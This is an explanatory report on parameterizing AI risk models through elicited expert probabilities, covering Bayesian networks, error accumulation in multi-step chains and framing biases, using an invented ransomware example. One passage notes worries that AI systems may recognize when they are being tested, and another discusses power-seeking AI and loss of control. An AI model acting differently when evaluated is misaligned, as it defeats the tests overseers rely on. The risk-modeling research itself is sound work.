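# Parameterizing AI risk models with elicited conditional probabilities

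## What numbers an AI risk model needs and why experts supply them

A quantitative AI risk model estimates how much harm could follow from the use or behavior of AI systems. It breaks the path to the harm into separate events and assigns a number to each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which nuclear engineers split a catastrophic failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the results. AI risk modelers use the same arithmetic, but there are no records for many of the events that matter to them. They therefore ask experts for the numbers through a structured procedure called elicitation.

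Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed treating risk as a "set of triplets", each consisting of something that could happen, how likely it is and what would follow. A simpler definition, in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, multiplies the probability of an event per year by its consequences, which gives risk in money per year. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use three factors: how often somebody sets off a chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much harm results when it does.

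### A small ransomware model

Suppose criminal groups break into companies' networks, lock the data and demand payment. An attempt succeeds only if the attacker completes three steps. All the figures below are invented.

| Quantity | Kind of number | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | Frequency | 100 |
| Attempts per group per year | Frequency | 20 |
| Attacker gains access | Probability | 0.5 |
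| Attacker spreads through the network, given access | Conditional probability | 0.4 |
| Attacker locks the data, given spread | Conditional probability | 0.5 |
| Damage per successful attack | Magnitude | $200,000 |

The groups make 100 × 20 = 2,000 attempts a year. The success rate is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%, so 200 attacks succeed. At $200,000 each, they cost $40 million a year.

Each uncertain event or quantity in such a model is a node. A node's parents are the other nodes on whose state its probability depends. "Spreads through the network" has one parent, "gains access", and its conditional probability table lists one probability for each state of that parent:

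| Does the attacker gain access? | Probability that the attacker spreads |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.4 |
| No | 0 |

A second two-state parent would double the table to four rows, and a third would double it again to eight, so modelers look for ways to fill large tables without asking experts about every row.

The nodes, the arrows from parents to the nodes that depend on them, and the tables together form a Bayesian network. *A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (2026) calls the diagram the qualitative part and the probabilities the quantitative part. Together, the two parts determine the probability of every combination of events. In this example, an attempt has four possible outcomes, whose probabilities add up to 1: it fails at access (0.5), gains access but fails to spread (0.3), spreads but fails to lock the data (0.1), or succeeds (0.1).

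The same numbers can also show where failed attempts were likely to have stopped. An attempt has a 0.9 probability of failing and a 0.5 probability of stopping at access, so about 56% of failed attempts stopped at access. A network can similarly use new evidence to revise a prior (the distribution held before the new data), and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks partly for that reason. The arrows in a network may not form a loop. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a standard network therefore cannot directly represent feedback, such as successful attacks drawing in new groups whose activity then leads companies to improve their defenses.

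In the first table, "given" means that each later probability applies only to attempts where the earlier steps succeeded. Across all attempts, attackers spread in only 20% of cases and lock the data in 10%. An expert who missed the condition might answer 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Those figures are correct as shares of all attempts, but multiplying them gives 0.01 instead of 0.1, so the model would output $4 million a year instead of $40 million.

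### Three kinds of number

Frequencies count things per year and have no upper limit. Conditional probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Magnitudes measure harm, in money or lives, and a few very large cases can dominate their average. An AI system could change any of these values. Uplift is the difference between a node's value when the attacker has the system and its baseline value without it. If AI help raised the chance of gaining access from 0.5 to 0.6, the invented model's total would rise from $40 million to $48 million. Modelers separate the number of groups from the number of attempts because AI might draw in newcomers without making anyone faster, or the reverse.

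Published models have the same structure but more steps. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine of them in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, including one for ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Its baseline has 10 groups making 200 attempts each, a success probability of 0.064 and damage of about $0.8 million per success, for a total of $102 million a year. The 0.064 is the product of the success probabilities of nine uncertain steps. Each step has at least an even chance of succeeding, but only about one attempt in 16 gets through all nine. The damage per success is the sum of $650,000 for recovery and an average ransom of $165,000, which assumes that 30% of victims pay $550,000 and the rest pay nothing.

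When nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change the values in this model, they disagreed much more about frequencies and magnitudes than about probabilities. Their disagreement about frequencies and magnitudes also grew as the AI system they were asked about became more capable. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that probabilities may have varied less partly because they can't exceed 1. Either way, the most uncertain values in a model of this kind are likely to be the counts and dollar amounts rather than the probabilities of the attack steps.

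### What an expert's range means

Experts give ranges as well as best guesses, and the ranges are easy to misread. Suppose an expert gives a 0.4 probability that an attacker with access will spread, with a range from 0.25 to 0.6. Each attacker either spreads or doesn't, so the 0.4 is a rate. About 400 of 1,000 attackers with access would spread. The range expresses the expert's doubt about that rate, so the true count might be 250 or 600.

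Companies also differ. An attacker might nearly always spread through a badly defended network and hardly ever through a well-defended one. The 0.4 averages over these differences, so the range should not reflect them. An expert with excellent data could report a range of 0.38 to 0.42 while knowing that targets vary enormously.

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues tell the language models they try as stand-in experts that the chance of success varies between attempts, and ask for the mean across all attempts. Human experts get four questions about each value: the lowest plausible figure, the highest, the best guess, and how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the interval contains the true value. These questions don't specify which kind of spread to report, so the analyst has to explain it.

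Propagation is the calculation of the model's total from the values at its nodes. When those values are ranges, this usually means Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each node from its range and calculates the total. One draw in the invented model might be 80 groups, 30 attempts each, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, and damage of $150,000, which gives a total of $32.4 million. After many thousands of draws, the totals form a distribution.

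That distribution describes uncertainty about the average annual damage, not how bad an unlucky year could be. A second layer of sampling could simulate the variation between individual attacks, but Murray and colleagues leave it out to keep the model simple. They concede that their ranges probably lead them to underestimate total risk where rare attacks do enormous damage, and they advise modeling such extremes separately.

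### Where the numbers could come from

Modelers can look for values in records of past incidents, tests of AI systems, and expert judgment. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, think combining all three is desirable but consider how to do so an open problem.

Incident records are the natural first source, but Murray and colleagues explain that those for cyberattacks have large gaps. Attackers publish little, and what they reveal typically concerns successful attacks, whereas calculating a success rate requires counting failures too. Victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations, and they can report only the attacks they noticed. Success rates for a particular step, by type of attacker and defender, are rare, as is information on how many groups exist and how often they try. Published statistics often leave their terms undefined. If 3,000 people work in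 ransomware, as the report estimates, one count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022 would imply about 500 a day for each of them. That count presumably includes every scan or phishing email.

The effect on a single number can be large. The same report estimates in three indirect ways how many attacks a ten-person group attempts in a year. The group's working hours would allow about 150. Dividing reported successes by an assumed success rate of 10% gives 350. Earning one paid ransom a month would take 400 attempts, again assuming 10%. The last two estimates therefore depend on the success rate, which is another number in the model. The modelers chose 200, with a range from 75 to 500. That choice fits the record poorly, because reported successes come to about 35 a year for such a group, while 200 attempts at the model's own success rate of 0.064 would produce about 13.

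Jackson and colleagues note that common databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's role, even when other sources confirm it. As attackers build AI into their ordinary work, it will also become harder to find evidence of what they could do without AI, which any estimate of uplift needs as a baseline.

Tests of AI systems are plentiful by comparison, but they don't directly measure the quantities a risk model estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a capability score as an input to a risk model, not its output. For example, a system's score on hacking exercises does not measure how many criminals will use the system, whom they will target, or how much a victim will lose. Scores can serve as risk indicators, which are measurable results used to infer a node's value, but that inference still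 requires someone's judgment. Benchmarks also stop being useful once systems solve nearly everything in them, and participants in the Jackson workshop worried that AI systems may recognize when they are being tested.

Uplift studies, which compare people's performance with and without AI help, come closer to measuring the quantity a modeler wants. But they are expensive, each applies to only one AI system, and their results go out of date quickly. Some are impossible in practice, such as a realistic trial of state hackers attacking espionage targets. Trials also cannot measure systems that do not exist yet, and modelers need values for those systems if a model is meant to inform decisions about them.

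That leaves experts, who can at least be asked for the exact quantity in the model, including its value under conditions nobody has observed. Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed judgments without any data to calibrate on, that elicitation takes time and money, and that mental biases affect the answers. A little evidence suggests that experts can still catch bad numbers. Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity specialist a baseline model with twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons supporting them. He objected to all three, but he knew that some values might be false, and two of his objections were mild. He suggested 60% for a value they had changed from 50% to 85%, and he called a figure they had raised from 70% to 90% "a little high". His corrections were in the right direction, but one reviewer and three numbers cannot establish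 how accurate such judgments are.

### How many questions that makes

In the ransomware model of Murray and colleagues, experts had to estimate ten quantities: six step probabilities, two frequencies and two amounts of damage. They had to estimate each one at five levels of AI capability, marked by progressively harder test tasks, which made 50 questions. Each question required four numbers, so each expert had to supply 200 numbers per round, along with written reasons. Over the study's two rounds, that comes to 400 numbers per expert and 3,600 for nine experts.

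The modelers had already shortened the list by leaving out steps that attackers complete at least 85% of the time without AI, since AI has little room to improve on those rates. Including those four steps would have brought the count to 70 questions. Even the invented model would need 30 questions to cover its six numbers at five capability levels.

Few people are both qualified and willing to answer. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Elicitation takes weeks or months of intermittent work. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine risk models, and language models supplied the estimates for the other eight.

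The work of producing the numbers runs in this order:

1. Choose a scenario and split the path to harm into nodes that somebody can estimate.
2. Set baseline values from whatever records exist.
3. Choose the experts and decide who answers which questions.
4. Word the questions and collect best guesses and ranges, usually in two rounds with a discussion in between.
5. Fill in the conditional probability tables, including the values for each level of AI capability.
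6. Allow for dependence between nodes and between experts.
7. Weight the experts and pool their estimates, before or after running the model.
8. Propagate the numbers to a final risk figure.
9. Update the numbers as incidents and test results come in.

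## Deciding how finely to split the model and which numbers to ask for

Murray and colleagues asked each ransomware expert 50 questions. They could instead have asked five, one for each level of AI capability, about how much damage attackers would do in a year with an AI system that capable. Modelers disagree about which approach gives the more accurate total. That depends on how errors in the separate steps combine and on whether the model leaves out something the experts would have considered.

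### Narrow questions or one direct question

The usual argument for splitting a model is that narrow questions are easier to answer. To estimate a year's damage directly, an expert has to weigh the number of attackers, their skill, the victims' defenses and the size of the losses all at once. Murray and colleagues add that a split model shows which steps hold attackers back, and so where better defenses would help most. Benchmarks also tend to test narrow skills, so a score is easier to link to one step than to the total damage.

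Splitting a step can also lose information. Experts often know how a step usually turns out without knowing every way to complete it, but once a modeler divides the step into specific methods, the model counts only those. Experts may also imagine different attacks. One might picture a patient intruder who spreads widely, while another pictures a hasty one who locks whatever data is in reach. Multiplying the first expert's figure for spreading by the second's figure for locking would give a probability that fits neither attack.

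In 2026 Jakub Kryś of SaferAI, the organization that developed these models, debated the question on the forum LessWrong with Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher. Roger guessed that cybersecurity experts would give better estimates if modelers described an AI system to them in detail and asked for the median annual damage. He still wanted the experts to explain their reasoning, because explanations make an estimate easier to check. Kryś replied that experts in SaferAI's workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about and their answers much easier to agree on. He conceded that combining the answers might cancel the gain.

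Roger said that easier agreement is a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and a structure the modelers chose hides that disagreement. In the invented ransomware model, two experts might accept all six values, which give $40 million a year. But one might expect $80 million, because successful attacks will attract new criminals, and the other $20 million, because companies will improve their defenses. The model's estimate would still be $40 million, and its results would show almost no disagreement.

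Kryś answered that experts who estimate a total may differ only because they have different scenarios in mind. Narrow questions let the modeler fix the scenario first, so that the remaining differences concern the values. Murray and colleagues, by contrast, think it is narrow questions that lead experts to picture different things. Both problems can occur, but each expert's direct estimate of a total at least comes from a single scenario. Kryś also allowed that averaging over the experts' different scenarios might be desirable, and said SaferAI had not tested this.

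Roger also objected that the models leave out reactions that could change the total a lot. Besides the feedback between attackers' profits and companies' defenses, he listed government intervention, kinds of attack that only AI makes possible, and defenders who use AI to find flaws in their own software. In the invented model, AI help in gaining access raised annual damage from $40 million to $48 million. If attempts also rose by 20% because attacks paid better, damage would reach $57.6 million, 44% above the original $40 million. If better defenses instead kept the chance of access at 0.55 rather than the assumed 0.6, damage would be $44 million, 10% above the original.

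Kryś agreed that the static design was probably the models' biggest drawback, but he was not confident that direct estimates would account for such reactions any better. Modeling the link between profit and attack frequency would also give experts more numbers to estimate. Apart from accuracy, he defended splitting because it shows where the risk comes from, which a total alone does not. SaferAI would like to ask both kinds of question and use the direct answers to check the split ones, but it has lacked the time and the money to pay experts. In the ransomware study, the check would have added five questions to the 50. Those five seem worth adding, since a large gap between the two totals would alert the modeler that something was missing.

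### How errors build up along a chain

If an attack has five steps and an expert puts each probability 10% too low, the product is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 of its true value, or about 41% too low, although no single answer looks bad.

Such errors are easier to follow in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. If the errors are independent, some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The typical error in the logarithm of the product then grows with the square root of the number of steps. If every step is wrong in the same direction and by the same proportion, nothing cancels, and the error grows with the number of steps itself. For an expert who is typically wrong by a factor of 1.2 on each step, the product is typically wrong by these factors:

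| Steps | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| 16 | 2.1 | 18.5 |

Real errors usually lie in between. If the typical error in the logarithm of each step is s, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the typical error for n steps is s√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)). With nine steps and a correlation of only 0.3, the factor rises from 1.7 to 2.7.

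Splitting beats a direct estimate when this combined error is smaller than the direct estimate's error. Suppose that experts who directly estimate the success rate of a nine-step attack are typically wrong by a factor of 3. If the errors in the steps are independent, the logarithmic error in each step must be less than a third of the direct estimate's, so each step must typically be wrong by a factor of less than 1.44. If the errors are fully shared, the logarithmic error must be less than a ninth, which is a factor of less than 1.13. More steps therefore help only if each new question is much easier than the one it replaces and the modeler has chosen the right steps.

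The answers are likely to share errors because the same person answers all the questions. Erik Jenner, commenting on a survey-based estimate of existential risk from AI, said some respondents stay close to 50% because anything else feels overconfident. He thought others fail to condition on the earlier steps even when asked to. In a long chain of fairly likely steps, both habits lower the product. Nine steps at 0.74 each give 0.067, close to the success rate in the published ransomware model. An expert who lowers each estimate to 0.62 gets 0.014, about a fifth as much.

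Jenner expected the opposite bias in models where any one of many routes leads to disaster. If there are ten independent routes with a 5% chance each, the chance of disaster is 40%. An expert who raises each estimate to 20% gets 89%.

### Experiments that compared split and direct estimates

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and gave them ten quantities to estimate. They randomly assigned some to estimate each quantity directly and others to estimate parts that multiply to it. They measured error as the factor separating an estimate from the truth. Some of the average errors were:

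| Quantity | Direct estimate | Split estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Men's pants made per year | 17 | 10 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or above, though not all the gains were statistically significant. It worsened the estimates for three of the four quantities of about 4,000 or less. Splitting worked badly on the immigration question because people disagreed as much about each part as about the total, so it replaced one hard question with several.

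These participants were not experts, and they estimated almanac facts rather than probabilities. But the frequencies and damages in a risk model are the same kind of quantity. The results support breaking a year's ransomware damage into groups, attempts and losses, but give little reason to divide an attack step whose probability experts can already place near 50%.

Research on splitting probabilities has often concerned a different operation, in which people estimate an event's probability by combining probabilities conditional on a related event. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived a formula for the random error in a split estimate from the properties of its components, and compared that error with the error of a direct answer. Kleinmuntz and colleagues (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective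 probabilities*, ran two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by giving conditional probabilities that the researchers combined. The researchers repeated the questionnaire to measure consistency, and scored accuracy by squared error. The split answers were both more consistent and more accurate than the direct ones. The researchers suggested that combining several answers evens out random errors and makes extreme probabilities less extreme.

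Combining answers in this way gives a weighted average, whereas the probability of an attack chain is a product. Suppose an expert thinks 30% of companies divide their networks into sealed-off sections, and that an intruder would spread in 20% of those companies and 60% of the rest. The overall probability that an intruder spreads is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48. If both conditional answers are 10% too low, this result is also 10% too low. But multiplying the probabilities of two chained steps, each 10% too low, gives a product 19% too low. The experiments support asking about easily distinguished cases and averaging over them, but they do not show that long chains are accurate.

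The results are mixed even for probabilities. In another experiment, untrained forecasters estimated the probabilities of compound events directly and also gave the component probabilities. The forecasts researchers calculated from these components were no better calibrated than the direct ones.

*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post by niplav, quotes a 2006 review that found few comparisons between forecasts made by splitting a question into parts and forecasts made directly. Several of the successes in that review involved separating trends and special events in time series, which has little in common with multiplying probabilities. The reviewers also warned that splitting can reduce accuracy if forecasters know less about the parts than about the whole, or if the extra questions tire them. Niplav estimates that four forecasters could run a small test of multiplied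 probabilities, with 70 forecasts, in under six hours.

### Where to stop splitting

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues drew on doubted that the available data justify very detailed models. Fine detail can give a false sense of accuracy while making the total depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. It also multiplies the possible correlations between quantities, since five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

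Murray and colleagues first separate frequency, probability of success and harm, and split the probability most finely. They then work by several rules, illustrated here with ransomware:

- Keep splitting until an expert can estimate each piece and each way AI could help has its own place, as with the number of groups and the attempts per group.
- Avoid a step whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path. "Steals an administrator's password" is a poor node if attackers who fail would simply switch to another plan.
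- Leave out steps the attack can do without, such as deleting logs.
- Count each cause of failure once. If "gains access" already covers getting past the email filter, the filter needs no node of its own.
- Leave a step whole if choosing its parts would add more error than letting experts consider every method at once. This is typical when records show how often a step succeeds but not how.

The first and last rules can conflict, and the modeler can't directly measure which error is larger. Suppose a modeler splits access into phishing, with a 0.3 chance of success, and exploiting a software flaw, with a 0.25 chance. If the attacker can try both independently, the chance of access is 1 − 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.475. Including stolen passwords, with a 0.1 chance, would raise it to about 0.53. An expert asked only for the overall chance of access might have thought of stolen passwords. Murray and colleagues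 acknowledge that their models don't account for unlisted routes.

### Finding the nodes worth an expert's time

A sensitivity analysis shows how much the model's total changes when one value changes. The modeler can start with rough ranges, move each node from its low value to its high value, and hold the others at their best guesses. With invented ranges, the small ransomware model gives:

| Node | Best guess | Rough range | Annual damage |
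|---|---|---|---|
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $50,000 to $600,000 | $10–120 million |
| Attempts per group | 20 | 10 to 50 | $20–100 million |
| Groups | 100 | 60 to 150 | $24–60 million |
| Spreads, given access | 0.4 | 0.25 to 0.6 | $25–60 million |
| Gains access | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | $32–48 million |
| Locks data, given spread | 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.55 | $36–44 million |

An hour with an expert on damage or attempts could reduce the uncertainty in the total far more than an hour on locking data. Murray and colleagues suggest using this kind of analysis to find the value whose uncertainty most raises the upper end of the risk, and also looking for the disagreements between experts that most affect the result. The screening depends on the accuracy of the rough ranges, though. A modeler who is overconfident about locking data will give it too narrow a range and conclude that it needs no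 attention. Changing one value at a time also misses cases in which several values rise together.

They used a simpler screen and didn't ask about AI's effect on steps with a baseline success rate above 85%. This rule is safer for skipping one step than for skipping several. Making one such step certain would increase the total by less than 18%, but the study skipped four. If each had a baseline of 85%, all four would succeed only 52% of the time, and AI that made them certain would nearly double the total.

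The rule also assumes that the baseline is right and that success rates can only rise. An undetected error like the one Murray and colleagues planted in their reviewer test, 85% in place of 50%, could lead a modeler to skip a step whose true success rate could double. Defenders might also use AI to cut a step's success rate, say from 90% to 45%. That would halve the total, but a model that fixes the step at 90% would not reflect the change. Before skipping a step, a modeler can ask one expert whether anything could plausibly lower its success rate.

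### When to ask for a bound or for no probability at all

A best guess with a range suits events that happen often enough to have a meaningful rate, such as intruders spreading through networks. It also suits counts and damages, for which the range often matters more than the best guess. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) writes that probability is often appropriate for cyberattacks because they are common enough to produce statistics and they follow steps that people can reason about. Lohn considers probability a poor fit for existential risks from AI, where the uncertainty comes more from ignorance than from randomness.

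A bound is more useful when evidence can rule out high values but cannot determine the true one. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years limits how common they can be. If nobody carries out a certain kind of attack in 30 years, and the rate is constant, a 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3/30, or one attack per decade. The bound does not apply if AI changes the rate. Multiplying bounds across a chain of steps also widens the range quickly. If each of nine steps has a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, the product could be anything from 0.002 to 0.39.

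Which numbers to ask for also depends on how they will be used. Jackson and colleagues suggest that setting or enforcing a risk threshold may require cautious upper-bound estimates, while a lower bound or the direction of an effect may be enough to choose between defenses.

For cases dominated by ignorance, Lohn proposes asking about the evidence for and against an outcome. His example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. One face in six is known to have a star, so the "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Two faces are known to be blank, so the "Plausibility", the share that the evidence has not ruled out, is 4/6. Someone asked for a single probability might answer 1/3, the share of stars among the faces seen. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three unseen faces.

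An expert can express a judgment about a catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1: belief that it will happen, belief that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. Both (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) therefore give a probability of 0.25, even though an expert who gives the first set claims to know everything relevant and one who gives the second claims to know almost nothing. Lohn applies this to a study in which a group worried about AI gave a 0.25 probability of extinction by 2100 and a group of skeptics gave 0.001. The two groups could have had the same belief that extinction will happen and differed only in their evidence against it and in how much they thought they didn't know, but nobody had asked them the questions that would settle this.

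Lohn recommends still asking experts for a probability, but also asking them separately how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong it is that it won't. He does not claim that the answers will be more accurate, and established methods for combining them can disagree. If one expert is 15% certain that a catastrophe will occur and 85% certain that it won't, and another is 20% and 80% certain, one method gives a combined Plausibility of 0.04 and another gives 0.32. The added questions are therefore more useful for finding out why experts disagree than for producing an input to a simulation.

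It may be too early to quantify some paths to harm. Kryś said that SaferAI was taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. If a larger model still needs a value for a node on such a path, the modeler can run the model with several values, label them as assumptions rather than expert estimates, and report how the total changes.

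## How the layout of the model changes the experts' answers

Before the experts answer any questions, a modeler decides which causes to show in the diagram and how to group the outcomes, and often adds a baseline figure beside each step. Psychologists have found that such choices change the probabilities people give for the same event, so two modelers could get different overall risk estimates from the same experts.

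### Causes missing from the diagram

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one to study how well people allow for causes they aren't shown. Experienced mechanics saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had seven main branches, including a weak battery, a faulty ignition system, vandalism and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group saw the tree without three of its branches. All the cars from those branches should have moved to "all other problems", but that category grew by only half that amount. People who weren't mechanics did much worse.

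Suppose an expert given a full list of ways into a company's network would attribute 40 of 100 break-ins to three particular routes and 5 to "other". If the modeler leaves those three routes off the list, "other" should rise to 45. If the expert moves only half of the 40 to "other", it reaches 25, and the expert spreads the remaining 20 across the routes still listed. Anyone planning defenses from these answers would spend too much on the listed routes.

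Expertise reduces this error but doesn't remove it. In the experiments in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still didn't adjust fully. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations: people may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which heading a cause belongs under, or trust that the tree is complete. People seem especially likely to trust the diagram in a risk study, where the modelers present it as the product of long research.

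To keep their models simple, Murray and colleagues set the leak term, the usual allowance for unlisted routes, to zero. Restoring it would help, but an expert asked to estimate it would face much the same task as the mechanics and would probably put it too low.

### Naming the parts of an event

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. The judged probability is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for the event, divided by the combined strength of the evidence for the event and for its alternative. If each has a strength of 3, the answer is 3/(3 + 3) = 50%. Naming specific ways the event could happen can bring more evidence to mind. If a question about whether an attacker gains access mentions phishing, software flaws and stolen passwords,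 and this raises the strength of the evidence for access from 3 to 4.5, the answer becomes 4.5/(4.5 + 3) = 60%. Naming ways the attacker could fail would lower the answer.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. At Stanford, 59 doctors read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest had the same list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The total probability of everything other than gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy should have been the same in both groups, but it averaged 50% with the short list and 69% with the long one. The probability of gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

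In another experiment, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv each judged the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a man after a heart attack, from death in the hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, yet the average answers added up to 164%. A risk study that asks a different expert about each pathway to harm could have the same problem, and adding up the answers is an easy way to check. The problem disappeared when there were only two outcomes. Half of a group of medical students gave the man a 78% chance of leaving the hospital alive, and the other half gave him a 21% chance of dying there.

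Naming examples of an event can also lower the probability people give it. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that naming typical examples made no difference, while naming atypical ones lowered the answers. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". In an earlier experiment with 162 students, which Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) describe in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, the average answer was 56% with no example, 57% with a typical one and 45% with an atypical one.

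The researchers think people consider the named examples instead of the ones that would otherwise come to mind. So an expert asked about gaining access "through a hacked printer, a stolen badge or any other route" might give a lower figure than one asked simply about gaining access. Students who had only memorized the untypical examples beforehand gave an average of 55%, which suggests that rare routes distort answers less in a briefing than in the question itself. The variety of the examples matters too. In four experiments with 1,115 people, reported in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai found that, overall, people gave higher probabilities when the examples were diverse, such as Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki for a trip to a European city, than when they were alike, such as Warsaw, Budapest and Prague.

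### The pull toward equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argued from five studies that people who have to divide 100% among several categories start by giving each the same share and then adjust too little. The answers therefore change with the number and grouping of the categories, an effect called partition dependence.

A simple formula captures the effect. If there are n categories and an expert gives weight w to equal shares, then

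answer = (1 − w) × belief + w × 1/n.

Suppose an expert believes that biological attacks would account for 10% of the serious harm that criminals could do with AI, and gives equal shares a weight of 0.4. With three categories, the answer is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 33.3% = 19%. With six, it is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 16.7% = 13%. In this invented example, the modeler gets from three categories to six by splitting cyberattacks into ransomware, theft, espionage and sabotage:

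| Pathway | Expert's belief | Answer with three categories | Answer with cyberattacks split into four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attacks | 10% | 19% | 13% |
| Cyberattacks | 70% | 55% | 69% |
| Everything else | 20% | 25% | 19% |

The expert's beliefs are the same in both layouts, but the three-category form makes biological attacks look 50% more important. Fischhoff and colleagues saw a similar effect in their fault tree, where presenting one branch as two made it seem more important.

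Answers to conditional questions also depend on how the form groups the possibilities. In *Partition-Edit-Count*, Fox proposed that people cross out the possibilities that the condition excludes, count the rest and answer with a ratio. Suppose a form lists phishing, software flaws, stolen passwords and insiders as ways into a network. Asked how likely phishing is if no insider was involved, an expert with little else to go on would cross out insiders and answer 1/3. If the form had grouped software flaws and stolen passwords as "technical methods", the expert would answer 1/2.

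Even the wording of a question can set the number of categories. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, while asking which day will be hottest suggests seven. Fox and Rottenstreich studied such effects in 2003, and Ding and Feldman ran a replication with 603 Americans, summarized in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025). Most of the effects reappeared, but seven of the eleven measured were smaller than in the original study and two were indistinguishable from zero. A weight of 0.4 may therefore be too high for many questions, particularly those on which experts have good data.

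### Long chains and long lists

A step that either succeeds or fails has two categories, so splitting probability equally between them would pull the estimated chance of success toward 50%. This may do little harm for a single step, but the effect accumulates over many steps, and its direction depends on whether the attack needs every step to succeed or only one.

Suppose the true probability of an attack's success is 40%. One modeler splits it into equally likely steps that must all succeed, and another splits it into equally likely, independent routes, any of which is enough. The expert knows the true value for every part but gives equal shares a weight of 0.4. The totals are:

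| Number of parts | All steps required | Any route sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% |
| 3 | 26% | 65% |
| 9 | 7% | 91% |

With nine required steps, the true probability of each is about 90%, but the expert answers 74%. With nine routes, the true probability of each is about 6%, but the expert answers 23%. These are the two biases Jenner described, and a modeler who wanted a particular conclusion could exploit either without giving the expert false information.

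Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the error of making an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into many required steps and giving each a modest probability. People keep their estimates too close to 50%, overlook other routes to the same outcome, and don't raise the probability of later steps enough to reflect success in the earlier ones. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 30% of the time. The average success rate across all attackers is 60% per step, and multiplying that over four steps gives 13%. But attackers who complete the first three steps are mostly skilled, so 88% of them complete the fourth. The true chance of completing all four steps is 33%.

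Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe uses a well-known chain of this kind. It multiplies six probabilities, beginning with whether people will be able to build such systems. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns the chain into an interactive model and includes estimates from the report's reviewers, whose median total was 9.15%. Six steps at 67% each would give about that total. Raising each step by 10 percentage points would give 21%, and lowering each by 10 would give 3%. Some reviewers were reluctant to accept the six steps, so the model has no total for them.

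Defenders of such chains can reply that if every conditional probability is right, the product is right, however many there are. A critic should therefore be able to point to a step whose probability is too low, which is harder with a single overall guess. Some outcomes also require many things to happen, and a rule against long chains would protect unlikely stories from scrutiny.

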